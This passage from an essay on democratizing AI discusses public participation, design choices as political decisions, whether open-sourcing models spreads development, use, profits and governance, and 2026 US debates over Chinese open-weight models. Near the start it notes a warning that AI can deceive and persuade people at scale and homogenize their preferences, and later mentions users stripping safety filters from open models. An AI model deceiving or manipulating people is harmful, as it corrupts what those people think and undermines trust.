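To address cost, Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which would also let more people take part. They think it is unfair to ask people to participate if they still cannot do so effectively, and that officials should find another way to learn what those people need. Seger hoped that technology would make participation cheaper. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports that aim, but finds only that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings. It also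 warns that AI can deceive and persuade people on a large scale and make their preferences more alike, which would be a serious fault in a tool for finding out what people think.

### Technical choices that are also political

Noorman and Swierstra agree with Himmelreich that AI needs democratic control only as part of a larger social system. But they reject his proposal that democratic institutions set broad rules and leave detailed design choices to experts, because they think design choices can decide political questions. In their example, a neighborhood shares solar power and uses AI to schedule electric car charging. One kind of model uses the power efficiently but gives drivers little control over when they charge. Another is less efficient but lets drivers choose their times in response to prices. An engineer who picks between them is also deciding how the neighbors share a scarce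 resource.

Their alternative borrows a framework from the political theorist Mark Warren. They use it to assess whether a system gives the people affected real power to take part, turns their separate views into a shared agenda, and enables the group to carry out its decisions, rather than choosing one model of democracy. Societies do these things through seven practices: recognizing one another as members, resisting, deliberating, voting, representing, joining groups and leaving them. Each practice has faults that another can offset. For example, deliberation lets people change their minds but may never end, while a vote settles the matter without explaining the decision. Wielinga and Buijsman group this alternative with work on how to democratize AI rather than why.

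The framework is more useful than a ranking for judging a particular exercise. Anthropic's exercise included a broad sample of Americans and combined their views by voting, but gave them no power to carry out the result. Their only way to resist a decision they disliked was to stop using Claude. A citizens' assembly convened by a company would add deliberation but might give participants no more power. But the framework does not specify how much weight each function deserves, so it cannot be used to settle whether a slow, inclusive process is better than a quick decision by an elected government.

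### Whether democratic control is possible

Some critics think that the public could never control the largest systems. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that small, specialized systems might be democratized, but that democratizing large language models is an illusion because building them takes so much expertise, organization and energy. It compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can operate.

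In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight "traps", or arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but are misconceived. They accept that democratization may have drawbacks, and warn only against dismissing it too early. In her own essay, Zimmermann says the claim that democratic control is impossible is self-fulfilling, since power will stay where it is if the public remains passive. She thinks citizens do not all need to become experts if journalists and activists can explain what is at stake. She grants that democracies are slow, divided and vulnerable to misinformation, but thinks control by corporate boards is worse, and that these faults are a reason to repair democratic institutions.

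On balance, the nuclear comparison helps her case, because people can decide whether to allow a technology without being able to build or run it. Few Austrians could have run a nuclear power station, but in a 1978 referendum voters decided not to open the country's first one, and it never operated. However, Austria had authority over a plant on its own soil, and would have much less over a model that a company trains in California and offers worldwide.

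## Does open-sourcing a model democratize AI?

Seger and colleagues hold that open-sourcing a model can help democratize AI but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In their September 2023 report, they wrote that open-sourcing "alone cannot fulfill the goal of AI democratization" and that people should not conflate open-sourcing with democratization.

Seger told Filan that open-sourcing is only a small part of democratizing development, which is itself just one of the four meanings. Treating open-sourcing and democratization as the same thing therefore leaves out a lot. But Seger's description understates the importance of open-sourcing, because a released model can also widen use and spread profits. The report makes a stronger case by assessing each of the four meanings separately.

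### What open weights contribute

| Meaning | What open weights add | What they leave undone | What else could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Outsiders can study, modify and learn from the model | Few groups can afford to train a leading model | Education, cloud computing, better internet access |
| Use | Developers can adapt the model to different needs | Most people still need a simple interface | Easy-to-use products, or a designated user for risky systems |
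| Profits | Users pay the developer less, and rivals can build competing products | Large companies keep their advantage in money and computing power | Taxes, the Windfall Clause, payment for training data |
| Governance | Outside developers gain some influence over the direction of research | The wider public gains very little | Public deliberation, changes to company structure, regulation |

Open-sourcing a model does most to democratize AI development, but mainly for people who can already build software. Open-source groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience have members on at least four continents, but Seger and colleagues describe the wider AI community as fairly uniform in wealth, culture, gender and location. Giving power to open-source developers is therefore different from giving it to the public.

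Open-sourcing a model may also strengthen its original developer. When outsiders improve the model, the developer can easily build their work into its own products because the architecture is the same. It can also hire people who already know its tools. The developer may therefore earn more in the long run by giving its model away, which limits how far open-sourcing spreads profits.

Open-sourcing does least to democratize governance, because someone who downloads a model has no say in what the laboratory builds next. The report's alternatives act on the company itself. A trust could hold a "golden share" that outvotes all the others, and randomly chosen members of the public could decide how to use it. A company could let a similar group elect its oversight board from a list of nominees. Governments could require developers to get permission before they release a large model.

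### Whether other methods could replace it

Open-sourcing is unnecessary for wider use, since anyone with an internet connection can use a hosted chatbot without downloading a model. Governments can tax AI companies whether or not they publish their models' weights. A parliament can also regulate a closed model, although its inspectors would need access to the model.

Development is the difficult case because some research requires much more access than other research. Outsiders can test what a model can do by sending it questions through an API. Research on making a model follow people's values usually requires fine-tuning, which some APIs allow within limits. Seger and colleagues concede that interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its behavior, needs full or nearly full access. They add that interpretability methods were not yet mature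 enough to run on the largest models, so releasing those models would not yet help this research much. This argument becomes weaker as the methods improve.

Limited access can hinder simpler studies too. The report cites researchers who wanted to measure the effect of training models to follow instructions. They left out a comparison between two families of OpenAI models because they could not tell whether the models differed only in this training.

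Open-sourcing is not strictly necessary even here, because a developer can provide nearly full access through a gated download or a research API. But the developer would then choose who studies the model, and might favor researchers whose work suits its commercial interests. The report borrows the phrase "independence by permissions" for research that is of high quality but limited to the questions the developer permits. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body drawn from several sectors could decide who gets access. Until such a body exists, open weights have the advantage of letting critics study a model without the company's approval.

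### Who decides on a release

Mostaque warned against control by an "unelected entity", but Stability AI, which decided to release Stable Diffusion, was one itself. Neither the artists whose styles the model could imitate nor the people whom users might depict in fake images had a vote on the release. Because users could easily disable the safety filter, Stability AI removed inappropriate content from the training data for later versions. It could not, however, recall the copies of the first version that people already had.

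Keeping a model closed is also one company's decision, and companies do so partly to protect their business. The ranking argument therefore supports letting the people affected decide, whether they choose to release the model or keep it closed. A government can later order a company to release a closed model but cannot undo an open release. This is a good reason to wait before releasing a model if a democratic process is likely to take up the question soon, but if none is coming, waiting leaves the company in control.

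Restrictions can also fail no matter who imposes them. A citizens' assembly that voted to restrict LLaMA or Google's DreamBooth, a technique for copying artistic styles, would have had the same trouble enforcing the restriction as the companies did.

A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched leading American models in several areas. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. If Kratsios is right, enforcing a democratic decision to restrict access to a model's abilities would require controlling both its weights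 and how people use its outputs.

### Running a strong model and training one

In 2023, Seger and colleagues expected advances in capability to come almost entirely from leading laboratories. In their view, open-source developers could contribute ideas but lacked the money, data and computing power to compete. This was one of their main reasons for thinking that open-sourcing would do little to distribute control.

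Open models have since come close to the leading closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on September 1 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index of AI performance, at 60% of the price. Mozilla cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that open models are about four months behind on average, and calculated a gap of 4.4 months itself from data on how long a task AI systems can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and many of the results for individual skills came from the companies that sell the models, but the estimates of the overall gap agree closely.

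Running the best open models is still hard. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below. In its survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which 27% named. Many people therefore use open models on someone else's machines. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights. These users still rent computing power, but they can switch between hosts more easily than customers of a closed model can.

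Training a leading model is harder still. Kimi K3 and earlier successful models came from companies, not volunteers. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) observed in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that well-funded private companies had trained all the strongest and most popular open models. In May 2025, one of Meta's Llama models had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 29,000 for a model from OLMo, a nonprofit project that also shares its training data and methods.

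The 2023 premise therefore holds for training, but open models could affect competition more than it implied. A company can release an open model that rivals the best closed ones, which may force other companies to lower their prices. Open weights could spread profits more widely than Seger and colleagues expected. There is less reason to revise their view of governance, because a handful of companies still decide which models to train and whether to release them.

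The computer scientist David Gray Widder and two colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They examine the models, data, labor, software frameworks and computing power that AI depends on. They conclude that openness can make a system more transparent and let people reuse and extend it, but does not by itself break up the concentration of power in AI. Large companies have often co-opted open-source software, and talk of "open" AI can help them do so again. These conclusions support Seger and colleagues, whose report quotes Widder on the resources needed to build AI from scratch. But stopping open releases would not break up the concentration of power either, which limits what their caution about open-sourcing can achieve.

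As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose that public money pay for running and adapting open models as well as training them, and that universities, national laboratories and other publicly accountable bodies host the models. Otherwise, they argue, AI may come to resemble a free library so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a private guide. They do not cite Seger and colleagues, but their reply to the claim that companies already provide cheap access, "Access is not governance", is close to the argument of the 2023 paper.

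They acknowledge that public bodies can be inefficient or influenced by the interests they are supposed to check, but point to successes such as the physics laboratory CERN. A more serious difficulty is that public control may not be democratic. Their list of approaches to public AI includes close state control of private companies, with China as an example. A public institution would democratize governance only if the people affected could influence it.

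### Protection from companies and governments

Some defenders of open weights value them because they let people avoid a company or government that they cannot influence. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes this case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted chatbot sends the plan to a company, which may have to give it to the authorities. A model on the dissident's own computer can do the same work without sending the plan to anyone. Closed models also usually require a credit card, which excludes billions of people. Giandana Gigena likewise argues in *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, that openness can give people more agency over AI.

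Structured access cannot easily provide this protection, because it works by keeping the developer in control. But the benefit is limited in practice. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants that activists need. The claim that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model is also overstated, since a government can block websites or seize a computer.

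The ranking argument, which gives precedence to the decisions of a democratic process, doesn't fully account for these users. A dissident in Iran has no such process at home. If the United States restricted the release of its models, the dissident would be affected without having a vote there either. A worldwide assembly could include people like the dissident, and Seger and colleagues note that public deliberation has gained some acceptance even under authoritarian governments, where organizers avoid calling it democratic. Neither is much help to someone who needs a private tool now, and a government that jails its critics is unlikely to let an assembly protect them.

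The authors have a better reply earlier in their argument, where they make the value of access depend on the interests of the people affected. A dissident's interests count even if no vote records them. This would justify releasing models that help people under authoritarian rule more than they help the police. It would not justify releasing every model, because governments can download open weights too, and a biological weapon would endanger dissidents as much as anyone else. The case for release is strongest for models that run on an ordinary laptop and are too weak to cause extreme harm.

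### Washington and Chinese open models

American officials debated in 2026 how far to restrict open models from China. News reports describe proposed measures against Chinese models, not against open weights in general, which is narrower than the claim by Mozilla's chief technology officer that "Washington debated a ban and declined it". The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's summary of *New York Times* reporting. The administration backed off for the time being after technology companies objected. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), it had considered similar steps the year before, but officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped them.

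Moonshot had already released Kimi K3, so the United States could only decide whether to try to limit American companies' use of it. An elected government made that decision, but companies had much more opportunity than the public to influence it. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organized against the restrictions through private calls and messages. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies building products on other firms' models want those models to be cheap.

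The government handled the question more openly in 2024. President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult experts and report back, and its published report found no need at that time to restrict open models, according to PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024). The Trump administration, by contrast, did not plan to publish its 2026 framework for pre-release testing of new models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Keeping the framework unpublished makes it hard for people to judge whether the testing process is legitimate.

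The companies also disagreed about safety. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that more than 150 companies eventually signed, likened open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Seger and colleagues had warned against this comparison in 2023. A programmer can often fix a software bug quickly, but flaws in a model are harder to fix, and a malicious user can refuse the improved version or remove the safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In a company statement, he worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years.

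Amodei opposed banning open weights as a category and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His position partly answers the objection in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) that rules penalizing open models would favor companies with closed ones. But the same test is less reliable for open models, because users can alter them after they pass. The 2023 report therefore recommended that testers fine-tune a model before its release, to find out what others could turn it into.

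The administration's voluntary testing framework initially excluded open models. A White House official said in August that the government wanted American open models to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Later that month the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models in the tests, as described in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). By November officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Such a rule would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them.
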